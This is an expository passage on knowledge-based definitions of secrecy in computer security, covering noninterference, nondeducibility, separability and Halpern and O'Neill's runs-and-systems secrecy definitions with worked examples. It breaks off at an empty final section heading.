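# Defining secrecy by what an observer can know: knowledge-based confidentiality in multi-agent systems

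## What is secrecy when it is defined by what an observer can know?

A system keeps a secret, on one long-standing view in computer security, when nobody who watches the system can come to know the secret from what they see. The view belongs to the study of information flow, which asks where information ends up inside and outside a system. The systems in question contain several agents, and an agent may be a person, a program or a piece of hardware. The *protected agent* is the one whose state or behaviour has to stay secret, and the *observer* is the one who must not find it out. (Most of the technical literature calls them "high" and "low".)

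Early work on security mostly concerned access control, the rules about which user may read or write which file. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes two problems with such rules. They describe a mechanism, so they give no guidance where the mechanism is inadequate, and it is easy to build a system that obeys them to the letter but is plainly insecure. Chong and Guo (2024), in *Language-Based Security*, point out that access control also does not cover what happens to information after it is accessed. A program allowed to read a file can then print the contents where anyone may look.

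The field lacked a definition of secrecy that was independent of any mechanism. Two ideas of what secrecy requires have shaped the field since. The first is that nothing the protected agent does may affect what the observer sees. The second is that the observer must be unable to deduce anything about the protected agent.

### Making no difference

Cohen (1977), in *Information Transmission in Computational Systems*, gave an early version of the first idea under the name *strong dependency*. In a system of named objects, such as variables or files, object $b$ strongly depends on object $a$ over a sequence of operations $H$ if running $H$ from two starting states that differ only in the value of $a$ can leave different values in $b$. If no such pair exists, $H$ transmits nothing from $a$ to $b$.

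Copying $a$ into $b$ is an obvious case of dependency, and a less obvious one is the instruction "if $a$ is true, set $b$ to $x$". Suppose $b$ starts at 40 and $x$ is 60. If $a$ is true, $b$ becomes 60. If $a$ is false, the instruction does nothing, but anyone who finds $b$ still at 40 can tell that $a$ was false. Earlier researchers had needed special terms for such cases. Cohen did not, because strong dependency is defined by comparing executions rather than by tracking what moves during a single one.

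The comparison has to run from end to end. Cohen considers a system in which one operation copies $a$ into $m$ if a switch $q$ is on, and another copies $m$ into $b$ if $q$ is off. Information can pass from $a$ to $m$ and from $m$ to $b$, but with $q$ fixed it can never pass from $a$ to $b$. Someone who inferred a flow from $a$ to $b$ by combining the two separate flows would report a leak that cannot happen.

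Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, applied the same kind of comparison to users who issue commands, and called the resulting requirement *noninterference*. Their system is a machine that starts in a fixed state, changes state with each command, and shows each user some output. Let $w$ be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and write $w_u$ for what user $u$ sees after the machine has carried out $w$. Let $p_G(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from the group $G$ struck out. Then $G$ does not interfere with a second group $G'$ if, for every $w$ and every $u$ in $G'$,

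$$[[w]]_u = [[p_G(w)]]_u.$$

The members of $G'$ see exactly what they would have seen if $G$ had done nothing. A parallel definition removes a set of commands instead of a group of users. Under this definition, if the commands that create, write, change and delete a file must not interfere with $u$, and the file did not exist at the start, the machine will always report to $u$ that the file does not exist, whatever others have done with it. Chong and Guo treat strong dependency as essentially today's definition of noninterference.

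McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* explains that noninterference assumes the machine is deterministic and its outputs depend only on its inputs. Noninterference also protects only the protected agent's inputs, but some machines produce secrets from material that is not secret. A cryptographic key generator, for example, takes an ordinary number as its seed and produces a secret key. Even if a public channel repeated every key, noninterference would still hold, because the protected agent gave no command that could be removed.

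### Giving nothing away

Goguen and Meseguer say they also excluded breaches in which someone infers what they may not know from what they may. The second founding idea starts from inference. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill, 2008) traces it to David Sutherland's 1986 notion of nondeducibility, under which an observer can never rule out any state of the protected agent.

Noninterference and knowledge-based secrecy are closer than this history suggests. Rushby reads the test for noninterference as an experiment in which the observer performs an action, looks at the output, and tries to learn from it what others have done. Recent work on programs often describes noninterference in terms of what an observer can learn. For example, *Wanilla* (2025), which presents a method for checking WebAssembly code, describes the confidentiality half of noninterference as an attacker's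 inability to learn secrets from public outputs. In *Assuming You Knew* (2026), Naumann calls the knowledge-based approach established and influential but says that a robust general framework for it "remains elusive".

### Runs, points and information sets

Defining what an observer can deduce requires a model of the possible facts and the observer's information. The usual model is the runs-and-systems framework in *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995). At any moment, each agent is in some *local state*, which contains all the information the agent has. A poker player's local state might include the player's own cards, the bets so far, and the fact that Alice likes to bluff. The *global state* of a system with $n$ agents is the list $(s_e, s_1, \ldots, s_n)$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s local state and $s_e$ is the state of the environment, which includes everything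 else relevant, such as messages in transit.

A *run* is a function $r$ that completely describes one possible history by giving the global state $r(m)$ at each time $m$. Agent $i$'s local state at time $m$ is $r_i(m)$. A *point* $(r,m)$ is a run together with a time. The *system* is the set of all possible runs.

Suppose the protected agent $j$ holds a bit that never changes. The observer $i$ has seen nothing at time 0 and receives a signal at time 1, when the history ends. Both agents can read a clock. In the constant version of the system, the signal is always 0, and in the copy version, it equals the bit. Each version has two runs, $r$, in which the bit is 0, and $s$, in which it is 1. Each run covers two times, so each version has four points.

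An agent cannot tell apart two points at which it has the same local state. The *information set* of agent $i$ at $(r,m)$ collects all the points that look the same to $i$ as the present one:

$$\mathcal{K}_i(r,m) = \{(r',m') : r'_i(m') = r_i(m)\}.$$

For the observer in the example, the information sets come out as follows.

| Point | Bit | Signal seen, constant version | Information set, constant version | Signal seen, copy version | Information set, copy version |
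|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(r,0)$ | 0 | none yet | $(r,0), (s,0)$ | none yet | $(r,0), (s,0)$ |
| $(s,0)$ | 1 | none yet | $(r,0), (s,0)$ | none yet | $(r,0), (s,0)$ |
| $(r,1)$ | 0 | 0 | $(r,1), (s,1)$ | 0 | $(r,1)$ |
| $(s,1)$ | 1 | 0 | $(r,1), (s,1)$ | 1 | $(s,1)$ |

Agent $i$ *knows* a fact $\varphi$ at a point, written $K_i\varphi$, if $\varphi$ holds throughout $i$'s information set at that point. The dual operator $P_i\varphi$ abbreviates $\neg K_i \neg\varphi$ and means that agent $i$ considers $\varphi$ possible, that is, $\varphi$ holds at one or more points of the set. Under this definition, whatever an agent knows is true, because the actual point belongs to its information set.

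In the constant version, the observer at $(r,1)$ considers both values of the bit possible, so $P_i(\text{bit}=0)$ and $P_i(\text{bit}=1)$ both hold and the bit stays secret. In the copy version, the observer considers only $(r,1)$ possible, so $K_i(\text{bit}=0)$ holds. The protected agent $j$ knows this, so $K_jK_i(\text{bit}=0)$ holds as well. This second layer of knowledge is easily lost, as in Fagin and colleagues' example of a sender who transmits a bit over a line that may drop messages. The receiver knows the bit once it arrives, but the sender does not know that the receiver knows it until an acknowledgement arrives.

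At $(r,1)$ the observer sees a 0 in both versions, but learns nothing from it in one and everything in the other, because the set of runs in which that 0 could have appeared is different. Cohen had made the same point about channels, borrowing from information theory the idea that how much a message conveys depends on the variety of messages that could have arrived, and so can't be determined from a single message. Current work on programs uses the same notion. *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (2026) explains an attacker's knowledge as the set of states in which the observed execution could have started.

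The first founding idea leads to the same conclusions here. Suppose the bit starts at 0 and the protected agent has one command, which sets it to 1. Removing that command changes the observer's signal from 1 to 0 in the copy version but does not change it in the constant version.

### Clocks and memory

Both agents in the example have a clock, and this matters more than one might expect. A system is *synchronous* if every agent always knows the time. In symbols, for every agent $i$ and all points $(r,m)$ and $(r',m')$,

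$$r_i(m) = r'_i(m') \;\Rightarrow\; m = m'.$$

In a variant of the constant version, the signal is still always 0, but it arrives at time 1 if the bit is 0 and at time 2 if the bit is 1. An observer with a clock knows the bit at time 1, from the signal or its absence. Without a clock, the observer's local state records only whether a signal has arrived. An observer who has received the 0 could be at $(r,1)$, $(r,2)$ or $(s,2)$, so it does not know the bit. Before the signal arrives, the observer could be at time 0 in either run, so it does not know the bit then either.

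Memory matters in a similar way. Nothing in the definition of a local state obliges it to contain what earlier ones contained. An agent has *perfect recall* if its present local state encodes the whole series of local states it has been through. To make this exact, Fagin and colleagues define an agent's *local-state sequence* at $(r,m)$ as the list of its local states in $r$ up to time $m$, with immediate repetitions left out, since an agent whose state has not changed has no way of noticing that time has passed. Agent $i$ has perfect recall if

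$$(r',m') \in \mathcal{K}_i(r,m) \;\Rightarrow\; i \text{ has the same local-state sequence at } (r,m) \text{ and } (r',m').$$

Suppose the copy version also has a time 2, when the observer's screen goes blank and the observer's local state holds only the clock reading and the blank screen. The information set at $(r,2)$ is then $\{(r,2),(s,2)\}$, so the observer no longer knows the bit it knew at time 1. Perfect recall fails because the observer's local state is the same in both runs at time 2, even though its local-state sequences differ at time 1. A secrecy check made only at time 2 would pass this system, although it had already shown the observer the bit. Halpern and O'Neill remark that nearly all models in the security literature assume perfect recall, usually without saying so. The assumption is an idealisation because it requires an agent to have at least as many possible local states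 as possible histories, and the number of histories can grow very large over a long period.

### What the observer is assumed to know already

The observer in this model knows which runs are possible. In the copy version, the observer can infer the bit from the signal only because it knows that no run has a signal that differs from the bit. The same assumption is standard for programs. In Naumann's attack model everyone knows the program, and Chong and Guo describe such knowledge as the typical assumption behind noninterference.

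If the observer does not know how the system works, the model needs additional runs to represent that ignorance. For example, if the observer cannot tell whether the signal is always 0 or a copy of the bit, the system has four runs. A signal of 1 occurs only when the bit is 1 and the channel copies it, so an observer who sees 1 learns both the bit and how the channel works. A signal of 0 is consistent with the other three runs, which leaves both unknown.

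Whoever designs or analyses the system must therefore decide carefully which runs belong in the set. Fagin and colleagues call representing a system well "far more of an art than a science". Including runs that cannot occur is dangerous because it enlarges the observer's information sets, so an analyst may certify as secret something that a better-informed observer could work out. Leaving out runs that can occur can make the observer seem to know too much. Cohen gives a simple example in which the range of possible values determines whether information is transmitted. Dividing $a$ by 20 and storing the whole-number result in $b$ transmits information in general, but none if $a$ can never exceed 7, because the result is then always 0.

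The observer also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which Halpern, Moses and Vardi discuss in *Algorithmic Knowledge* as the logical omniscience problem. Someone outside the system ascribes this knowledge, so the assumption is not a claim about psychology, where it would be absurd. Fagin and colleagues are willing to ascribe knowledge even to a wire, which nobody supposes computes anything or could answer a question. For secrecy the idealisation is cautious, since a weaker reasoner cannot deduce anything from the observer's local state that a perfect reasoner cannot. But it also means that an observer counts as knowing the content of a coded message whenever the code and the message together determine it, even if working it out would take centuries.

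The two founding ideas agree in the case of one bit and one signal, but they can disagree. Suppose a public coin toss had fixed the bit and the observer had watched the coin. The observer would know the bit even though nothing the protected agent did had affected what the observer saw. Two questions remain. The first is how to state exactly what an observer must not come to know when agents act on one another over time. The second is whether such a statement describes information escaping from an agent better than an account of what influences what.

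## What does nondeducibility require?

David Sutherland's 1986 definition of nondeducibility starts from a set $W$ of *worlds*, which are the ways the system could be. A world can be a momentary state, a point or a whole history. Two *information functions* on $W$ pick out the parts of a world that matter: $g(w)$ is what the observer sees in world $w$, and $h(w)$ is the secret. As Halpern and O'Neill state it, the condition is that for all worlds $w$ and $w'$ in $W$ there is a world $w''$ in $W$ such that

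$$g(w'') = g(w) \quad\text{and}\quad h(w'') = h(w').$$

Nondeducibility requires that, for any observation that occurs in some world and any value of the secret that occurs in some world, there is a world in which the two occur together.

Suppose $W$ consists of four worlds, $(a,x)$, $(a,y)$, $(b,x)$ and $(b,y)$. The observer sees the first letter, and the second letter is secret. If $w$ is $(a,x)$ and $w'$ is $(b,y)$, the condition requires a world with the first letter of $w$ and the second letter of $w'$, and $(a,y)$ is in $W$. Every other choice of $w$ and $w'$ works too, because $W$ contains every combination of first and second letters. Whichever letter the observer sees, the secret could still be $x$ or $y$.

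If $(b,y)$ is removed, an observer who sees $b$ can only be in $(b,x)$ and therefore knows that the secret is $x$. The condition fails for $w = (b,x)$ and $w' = (a,y)$, because the world it requires, $(b,y)$, is missing. An observer who sees $a$ still learns nothing, but the condition covers every observation, so one revealing observation is enough to violate it. Removing $(b,x)$ as well would restore nondeducibility, since the observer would then always see $a$.

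If the worlds are points and $g$ gives the observer's local state, then the worlds that share a value of $g$ form one of the observer's information sets. Nondeducibility requires every value that the secret takes somewhere in $W$ to occur in each of these sets. If the secret is $x$ in every world, the condition holds trivially, even though the observer knows that the secret is $x$, because the observer knew this before making any observation.

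### Symmetry

The condition is symmetric in $g$ and $h$. Exchanging them gives the same condition with $w$ and $w'$ swapped, so $g$ reveals nothing about $h$ exactly when $h$ reveals nothing about $g$. The system with three worlds therefore leaks in both directions. Someone who sees $y$ can only be in $(a,y)$ and so knows that the first letter is $a$.

McLean derives the symmetry from probabilities. Let $L$ be some values on the observer's side and $H$ some values on the protected side, each with positive probability. Nondeducibility requires that $p(H \mid L) > 0$ for every such pair. But

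$$p(H \mid L)\,p(L) = p(L \mid H)\,p(H),$$

so $p(H \mid L)$ is positive exactly when $p(L \mid H)$ is.

This troubled people who wanted to protect only one side. Most security policies let information pass from the observer to the protected agent, and some depend on it. For example, an audit log records what ordinary users do so that an administrator can read it. If the log is part of the protected state, a user who has just written a word to a file can rule out every state in which the log lacks that word. Nondeducibility then fails, even though the user has learned only that the log works.

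McLean explains that Sutherland's model avoids this problem by defining the secret as the sequence of the protected agent's inputs, and the observation as the sequence of the observer's inputs and outputs. A log that the system writes as output then no longer counts as part of the secret. McLean's second example is still a problem under these narrower definitions. One user must enter a number from some set, and the system shows the number to a second user, who must enter a different one. If the first user enters 7, the second cannot, so an observation and a secret can each be possible but not occur together. McLean considers this system intuitively secure because information actually flows from the first user to the second, and he concludes that nondeducibility measures shared information rather than flow. The definition could avoid the problem only if it applied solely to systems that accept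 any input at any time, and McLean sees no reason why a concept of information flow should impose that restriction.

Halpern and O'Neill reply that symmetry between the functions $g$ and $h$ need not mean symmetry between the agents. For example, the observer in the four worlds might type the first letter while the protected agent chooses the second. The protected agent also has a log of what the observer typed, so its local state contains both letters. If $h$ returns this whole state, nondeducibility fails, because an observer who typed $a$ can rule out the state $(b,x)$. If $h$ returns only the second letter, nondeducibility holds.

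To check whether the observer has any secrets from the protected agent, we must treat everything the protected agent sees, including the log, as the observation. The protected agent always knows the first letter, so secrecy holds in only one direction. Secrecy between the agents is symmetric when it covers the whole local state of each, but not when only part of a state needs protection.

This reply deals with the audit log but not with the two numbers, where the second user's number is itself the secret and a first user who entered 7 does know that it isn't 7. Whether that is a breach depends on whether secrecy is defined by what the observer can know or by what has influenced what the observer sees.

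### Protecting all behaviour or only inputs

Much of the security literature describes a system by its *traces*, which are records of inputs and outputs. A synchronous trace is an infinite sequence with one entry per time step, listing both agents' inputs and outputs at that step. A system is a set $\Sigma$ of traces. Agent $i$ is the observer and agent $j$ is the protected agent. The notation $\tau|_i$ means the observer's inputs and outputs in trace $\tau$, $\tau|_j$ means the protected agent's, and $\tau|_{j,\text{in}}$ means the protected agent's inputs alone.

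*Separability*, which McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, introduced, requires that any observer's view can occur with any protected behaviour:

$$\forall \tau, \tau' \in \Sigma \;\; \exists \tau'' \in \Sigma: \quad \tau''|_i = \tau|_i \;\text{ and }\; \tau''|_j = \tau'|_j.$$

*Generalized noninterference*, which McCullough proposed in 1987, leaves the protected agent's outputs free:

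$$\forall \tau, \tau' \in \Sigma \;\; \exists \tau'' \in \Sigma: \quad \tau''|_i = \tau|_i \;\text{ and }\; \tau''|_{j,\text{in}} = \tau'|_{j,\text{in}}.$$

Both are nondeducibility with traces as the worlds and $g(\tau) = \tau|_i$. For separability, $h(\tau) = \tau|_j$, and for generalized noninterference, $h(\tau) = \tau|_{j,\text{in}}$. (This is McLean's version of generalized noninterference. McCullough's original is slightly stronger, because it lets the protected agent's outputs change only after the point at which its inputs change.)

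Halpern and Petride (2018), in *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions*, give a small system that satisfies one of the two properties but not the other. It has four traces, and in each the same values repeat forever.

| Trace | Protected agent's input | Protected agent's output | Observer's input | Observer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
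| $\sigma_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\sigma_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sigma_4$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An observer who sees only 0s could be in $\sigma_1$ or $\sigma_3$, so the protected agent's input could be 1 or 0. An observer who sees only 1s could be in $\sigma_2$ or $\sigma_4$, so again the input could be either. Generalized noninterference therefore holds. Separability fails, because an observer who sees 0s knows that the protected agent's output equals its input. The protected agent can always work out the observer's input, which is 0 when its own input and output agree and 1 when they differ.

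Separability is stronger than generalized noninterference in both directions. Halpern and Petride take the 16 traces in which each of the four values is constantly 0 or constantly 1, and remove the one in which the protected agent has two 1s and the observer has two 0s. What each agent sees is still compatible with every input the other could give. But an observer with two 0s can rule out two 1s for the protected agent, so the system is not separable.

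Separability protects everything the protected agent does and sees. McLean considers it close to ideal for nondeterministic systems, though limited because the observer's actions must not affect the protected agent's inputs or outputs. Protected users may still read the observer's channels directly, but the system cannot send them an audit file as output. Halpern and Petride agree that a separable system is secure under any reasonable definition, but they think separability is unrealistic in practice because it amounts to giving each agent an independent subsystem.

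Generalized noninterference permits the audit file but protects only inputs, so the key generator that publishes every key passes this test, as it passed the original one. Separability rejects that generator because a published key rules out every other key on the protected side. But separability can also reject a generator that publishes nothing, because an observer who supplies the seed and knows the program can calculate the key.

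McLean's remedy in the earlier paper is to count the program as a protected input. An observer who knows the seed but not the program then can't calculate the key. Publishing the key violates generalized noninterference, as it should, because the key rules out every program that would have turned the seed into something else. The remedy does not help when the protected agent wants to leak, because generalized noninterference still allows the agent to send messages through an exclusive-or channel by choosing its inputs based on outputs it has already seen.

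McCullough abandoned generalized noninterference for a different reason. Two systems can each satisfy it but fail to satisfy it when connected, so McCullough adopted a stronger property called *restrictiveness*. McLean found that connecting two systems preserves generalized noninterference if one system's outputs become the other's inputs and nothing comes back, but may not if the second system also feeds the first. Both kinds of connection preserve separability.

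Infinite traces cause a further difficulty, which Halpern and O'Neill illustrate with a system whose protected agent inputs either 0 forever or 1 forever. In every trace but one, the observer sees a finite number of 0s followed by 1s forever, and this can happen with either input. In the remaining trace, the observer sees 0 forever and the protected input is 0. The matching trace with input 1 is missing, so both separability and generalized noninterference fail. But an observer only ever sees a finite sequence, and after any finite number of 0s still considers both inputs possible.

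Halpern and O'Neill think it unreasonable to treat this as a leak. The discrepancy disappears in *limit closed* systems, where separability coincides with synchronous secrecy, Halpern and O'Neill's condition on what the observer can know at each moment. A system is limit closed if it contains every trace whose finite beginnings are each the beginning of some trace in the system.

### Systems with more than one possible outcome

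Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference works only for deterministic machines, because its definition requires exactly one possible output to the observer with the protected agent's commands and exactly one without them. Suppose a machine shows the observer a random 0 or 1, whatever the protected agent does. It might show 1 in a run with the protected agent's command and 0 in a run without it. The command did not cause the difference, but the equation defining noninterference cannot express this. According to *A Unifying Approach to the Security of Distributed and Multi-Threaded Programs*, Sutherland developed nondeducibility because deterministic machines did not adequately model such systems.

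Under nondeducibility, each additional outcome simply counts as another world. The random machine has four worlds, since the protected agent either gives the command or doesn't, and the digit is either 0 or 1. All four combinations are possible, so an observer who sees the digit can't deduce whether the agent gave the command.

Generalized noninterference also allows earlier outputs to affect what can happen later. In one of McLean's examples, a system that receives input $a$ may output $x$ or $y$. If the next input is $b$, the system can respond with $c$ after $x$ but not after $y$. The inputs alone don't determine this system's behaviour, although the original definition assumes they do.

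Noninterference can be extended to nondeterministic systems in more than one way, and the resulting definitions are not equivalent. Noce (2014), in *Noninterference Security in Communicating Sequential Processes*, argues that any extension should rest on a mathematically precise theory of nondeterminism and should be at least as strong as the original when the system is deterministic. Noce gives a definition for processes written in Hoare's notation for communicating programs and proves that it is stronger than generalized noninterference.

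Defining secrecy by the whole set of possibilities also has a drawback, because removing some of them can create a leak. Removing $(b,y)$ from the four worlds did this, and McLean shows that the same can happen with traces. A system that includes every possible trace is separable, because every combination of views occurs in it. But a system with only the traces in which the observer's output always repeats the protected agent's previous input is a subset of the first, and it reveals every input.

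Ordinary requirements still hold when traces are removed from a system. If the protected agent's output is the sum of the two agents' inputs in every trace, it is also the sum in any subset of those traces. A programmer can therefore normally settle the choices a specification leaves open in any convenient way, since doing so only removes traces. But an implementation can stay within a specification that satisfies nondeducibility and still leak, because the secret may depend on behaviour that the specification allows but the implementation never produces.

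## How do Halpern and O'Neill define secrecy among agents who interact over time?

Sutherland's definition works with any set of worlds, so it does not specify when the observer looks or how much it remembers. Halpern and O'Neill take the worlds to be the points of a system. At each point, the observer sees its whole local state, including any clock or memory in it. In the abstract of the journal version, they present their definitions as extensions of Sutherland's and of an older one by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The strictest of Halpern and O'Neill's definitions cannot hold in any system whose agents know the time, and their other definitions relax it in different ways.

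### Total secrecy and f-secrecy

The protected agent $j$ maintains *total secrecy* with respect to the observer $i$ if, for all points $(r,m)$ and $(r',m')$,

$$\mathcal{K}_i(r,m) \cap \mathcal{K}_j(r',m') \neq \emptyset.$$

The first set contains the points the observer considers possible at $(r,m)$. The second contains every point at which the protected agent has the same local state as at $(r',m')$. If the two sets share a point, the observer cannot rule out that the protected agent is in that state. Since the condition covers every pair of points, the observer must always consider possible every local state the protected agent has in any run. This is nondeducibility with $g(r,m) = r_i(m)$ and $h(r,m) = r_j(m)$, and it is symmetric for the same reason.

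Often only part of the protected agent's state needs protection. A *$j$-information function* $f$ assigns a value to each point and depends only on $j$'s local state, so $f(r,m) = f(r',m')$ whenever $r_j(m) = r'_j(m')$. Let $f^{-1}(v)$ be the set of points at which $f$ has the value $v$. *Total f-secrecy* requires this set to meet each of the observer's information sets, whichever value of $f$ we choose:

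$$f^{-1}(v) \cap \mathcal{K}_i(r,m) \neq \emptyset.$$

Halpern and O'Neill suggest thinking of $f$ as another agent, one that never has more information than $j$. If $f$ returns the whole local state, total f-secrecy is the same as total secrecy.

An encrypted bit shows the difference between total secrecy and total f-secrecy. Suppose the protected agent holds a bit and a one-bit key, and all four combinations are possible. The observer sees 0 if the bit and the key are equal and 1 if they differ. Nobody has a clock and nothing changes. An observer who sees 1 can rule out the local state in which the bit and the key are both 1, so total secrecy fails. If $f$ returns only the bit, total f-secrecy holds, because either value of the bit is compatible with whatever the observer sees.

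### What a clock does to total secrecy

The constant version of the earlier system, with one secret bit and a signal that is always 0, should satisfy any reasonable definition of secrecy. It has two runs, $r$ with bit 0 and $s$ with bit 1, and two times, 0 and 1. The protected agent's local state consists of the bit and the clock reading, so each of its information sets contains a single point. The table shows which of these sets intersect each of the observer's information sets.

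| Observer's information set | $\mathcal{K}_j(r,0)$: bit 0, time 0 | $\mathcal{K}_j(s,0)$: bit 1, time 0 | $\mathcal{K}_j(r,1)$: bit 0, time 1 | $\mathcal{K}_j(s,1)$: bit 1, time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At time 0: $(r,0), (s,0)$ | meets | meets | empty | empty |
| At time 1: $(r,1), (s,1)$ | empty | empty | meets | meets |

Total secrecy fails in half of the cells, all of them cells where the two times differ. At time 0, the observer can rule out the state "bit 1, time 1" only because it knows that the time is 0. Total secrecy fails for the same reason in every synchronous system with more than one time, since an information set of one agent at time 0 never shares a point with an information set of the other at time 1.

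In this small system, f-secrecy avoids the problem. If $f$ returns the bit without the clock reading, then $f^{-1}(0)$ is $\{(r,0),(r,1)\}$ and $f^{-1}(1)$ is $\{(s,0),(s,1)\}$, and both intersect each of the observer's information sets. But this works only because the bit never changes. Suppose the protected agent gives an input at every tick and $f$ returns the list of inputs so far. The length of the list then equals the time, so an observer with a clock can rule out every list that is too long or too short. The definition therefore has to state separately that the observer may know the time.

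### Run-based secrecy

One way to do this is to compare whole runs instead of points. For a set $U$ of points, let $\mathcal{R}(U)$ be the set of runs that pass through a point of $U$. *Run-based secrecy* requires that for all points $(r,m)$ and $(r',m')$,

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{K}_j(r',m')) \cap \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{K}_i(r,m)) \neq \emptyset.$$

For each local state of the observer and each local state of the protected agent, some run must contain both, though they may occur at different times. The observer must always consider it possible that the protected agent has been, is or will be in any of its local states.

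In the constant version, each of the observer's information sets contains points from both runs. Every local state of the protected agent occurs in one of those runs, so run-based secrecy holds despite the clocks. In the copy version, where the signal equals the bit, an observer at $(r,1)$ considers only run $r$ possible. The state "bit 1, time 1" occurs only in $s$, so run-based secrecy fails, as it should.

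### C-secrecy

The other way keeps the comparison between points but reduces the number of pairs it covers. An *$i$-allowability function* $C$ assigns to each point $(r,m)$ a set of points $C(r,m)$ that includes all of $\mathcal{K}_i(r,m)$. The observer may rule out the points outside $C(r,m)$ without any breach of secrecy. The protected agent maintains *C-secrecy* if, for every point $(r,m)$ and every point $(r',m')$ in $C(r,m)$,

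$$\mathcal{K}_i(r,m) \cap \mathcal{K}_j(r',m') \neq \emptyset.$$

C-secrecy is the same as total secrecy when the allowability function returns every point of the system each time. If $C(r,m)$ is just $\mathcal{K}_i(r,m)$, every system satisfies C-secrecy, even one that shows the observer every secret, because any point $(r',m')$ in the observer's information set also belongs to $\mathcal{K}_j(r',m')$. Someone therefore has to choose $C$ as a policy, on grounds other than what the observer actually finds out.

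To let the observer know the time and nothing else, Halpern and O'Neill use $S(r,m) = \{(r',m) : r' \in \mathcal{R}\}$, the set of all points at time $m$. C-secrecy with this function is *synchronous secrecy*. In a synchronous system, it requires that for all runs $r$ and $r'$ and every time $m$,

$$\mathcal{K}_i(r,m) \cap \mathcal{K}_j(r',m) \neq \emptyset.$$

For the constant version, this removes the four cells of the table that compare different times, and the information sets intersect in the remaining four. The copy version still fails, because at time 1 the observer's information set in run $r$ is $\{(r,1)\}$, which does not intersect $\mathcal{K}_j(s,1) = \{(s,1)\}$.

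*Semisynchronous* systems fall between those with perfect clocks and those with no clocks. Agents know the time to within some tolerance $\epsilon$, so at time 5 an agent knows only that the time is between $5-\epsilon$ and $5+\epsilon$. Total secrecy is impossible here too, because the observer can rule out states that occur only in the distant past or future. The suitable allowability function is $SS(r,m) = \{(r',m') : |m - m'| \leq \epsilon\}$. According to Halpern and O'Neill, the security literature had hardly considered such systems, and they believe that any definition of secrecy for them will need something like an allowability function.

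An information function $f$ and an allowability function $C$ can also be combined. The condition is then that $\mathcal{K}_i(r,m)$ intersects $f^{-1}(v)$ for every value $v$ that $f$ takes in $C(r,m)$. With $S$ as the allowability function, this is synchronous $f$-secrecy. An observer may then know the time, but the protected agent's list of inputs can still be secret in the sense that every list of the right length remains possible.

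Some ordinary policies do not fit even this combination. Biskup and Tadros (2010), in *Policy-Based Secrecy in the Runs & Systems Framework and Controlled Query Evaluation*, discuss a database whose user may learn that either of two statements, $a$ and $b$, is false but must never learn that either is true. The user asks whether at least one of them is true and then whether $a$ is true. If both are false, the database answers both questions truthfully. Otherwise it answers yes to the first and refuses the second. It has to refuse even when $a$ is false, because the user could infer from "no" that $b$ is true. If it refused only when $a$ was true, the user could infer from the refusal that $a$ is true.

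This policy requires that the user's information set always contain a point where $a$ is false and a point where $b$ is false. A single point where both are false satisfies both requirements. No information function can express this, because different values of $f$ correspond to disjoint sets of states, but the states in which $a$ is false overlap with those in which $b$ is false. C-secrecy cannot express it either, because it requires particular local states to remain possible, whereas any state in which $a$ is false meets the policy's first requirement. Biskup and Tadros therefore let the protected agent declare, at each point, a list of sets of its local states, and require that the observer consider possible at least one state from each set. They show that total f-secrecy and C-secrecy are special cases of this *policy-based secrecy*.

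### How the definitions relate, and what memory has to do with it

Total secrecy implies all the other definitions because C-secrecy applies the same condition to fewer pairs of points, and two information sets that share a point also share the run containing it.

Synchronous and run-based secrecy do not imply each other in general, but Halpern and O'Neill prove that they are equivalent in a synchronous system where both agents have perfect recall (Proposition 3.10). Suppose synchronous secrecy holds. Take the observer's local state $r_i(m)$ at time $m$ in run $r$ and the protected agent's local state $r'_j(m')$ at time $m'$ in run $r'$, and let $n$ be the later of the two times. By synchronous secrecy, there is a run $r''$ in which, at time $n$, the observer has the local state it has in $r$ and the protected agent has the one it has in $r'$. Because both agents remember their pasts, in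 $r''$ the observer must have been in state $r_i(m)$ at time $m$, and the protected agent in state $r'_j(m')$ at time $m'$. Run $r''$ therefore contains both original states, as run-based secrecy requires.

The other direction requires agents to have clocks, but not to remember the past. For any two local states that occur at the same time $m$, run-based secrecy guarantees a run that contains both. Since each local state includes the clock reading, both must occur in that run at time $m$.

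Halpern and O'Neill use a two-run system to show that the equivalence fails without perfect recall. We can picture the system as a card game. At time 0 the observer glimpses the card that the protected agent is about to receive. At time 1 the protected agent receives the card, and the observer forgets it. Synchronous secrecy holds because the protected agent's local state does not depend on the card at time 0, and the observer no longer knows the card at time 1. Run-based secrecy fails because the observer knows at time 0 which card the protected agent will hold.

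Both definitions are symmetric, so the example still works if the two agents swap places, and the result is more worrying. The protected agent holds a key at time 0. At time 1 it erases the key, and the observer receives a copy. The observer knows the key from then on, but synchronous secrecy holds because the protected agent's local state at time 1 is the same whatever the key was. An analyst could easily build a model like this, since programs commonly wipe their keys after use. Run-based secrecy is violated in this example. Synchronous secrecy would also be violated if the protected agent had perfect recall, because its state at time 1 would still encode the key.

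Run-based secrecy can also hold despite a leak when the protected agent has neither a clock nor a memory. Suppose there are two possible runs, and the observer always knows which one it is in. The agent goes to a clinic and then a bank in one run, and to the bank and then the clinic in the other. Run-based secrecy holds because both runs contain the states of being at the clinic and being at the bank, yet the observer knows the order of the visits. If the agent remembered its visits, the local state of being at the bank with no earlier visit would occur in only one run, so run-based secrecy would fail.

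Without clocks and memory, run-based secrecy can also hold when the observer knows something about the protected agent's current state. Halpern and O'Neill describe a system of three runs in which the observer can tell that the protected agent is not in a certain state now but cannot rule out that it was in that state earlier. Total and synchronous secrecy both fail in this system.

Proposition 3.9 extends one direction of the equivalence to systems without exact clocks. If both agents have perfect recall and $C$ *depends only on timing*, then C-secrecy implies run-based secrecy. Roughly, $C$ depends only on timing if what the observer may rule out depends on when something happens, not on which run it happens in. The synchronous and semisynchronous functions both meet this condition. The converse is false, since the constant version satisfies run-based secrecy but not total secrecy.

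### Secrecy as a limit on knowledge

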